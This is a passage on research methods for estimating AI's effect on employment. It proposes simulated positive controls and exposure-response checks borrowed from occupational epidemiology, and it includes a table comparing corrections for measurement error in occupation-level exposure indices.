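A positive control is a known effect, such as the link between silica and lung cancer that Ohlander and colleagues used to test a less detailed matrix. No effect of AI on employment is as well established, but researchers can simulate one. They could take payroll records from before 2020, randomly label workers as AI users according to their occupations' surveyed adoption rates, and delete the jobs of 5% of those users. With adoption of 70% in the top fifth and 39% elsewhere, the standard comparison should show that the top fifth lost about 1.6 percentage points more jobs. Repeating this hundreds of times would show how often the design detects the simulated effect, and how often events in a few large occupations hide it.

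Cooper and colleagues also suggest checking whether an effect is strongest where exposure is unmistakable. Studies of the solvent trichloroethylene found the strongest association with kidney cancer where exposure was highest and none where it was low. The comparable test for AI would be whether employment changed most in occupations where nearly everyone uses it, not merely in those with high scores.

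Controls should come before the other methods, because correcting for measurement error also enlarges any bias from confounding.

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative bias analysis | Plausible ranges for each error | Mislabelling, and confounding if given its own range | Errors the researcher has not thought of |
| SIMEX | The size of the random error | Shrinkage caused by random error | Shared mistakes related to true exposure or the outcome |
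| Berkson adjustment | The spread of exposure within each occupation | Distortion in logistic and Poisson models | Wrong occupation averages |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | The structure and likely size of every error | Shared and individual errors together | Errors whose size is only a guess |
| One index as an instrument | Two indices with unrelated errors | Each index's own random error | Mistakes the indices share |
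| Bounds from several indices | At least four indices with unrelated errors | Random error and differences in scale and shape | Mistakes or curvature common to all |
| Control outcomes | An effect known to be absent or present | Nothing directly, but they reveal bias | Bias that does not affect the control |
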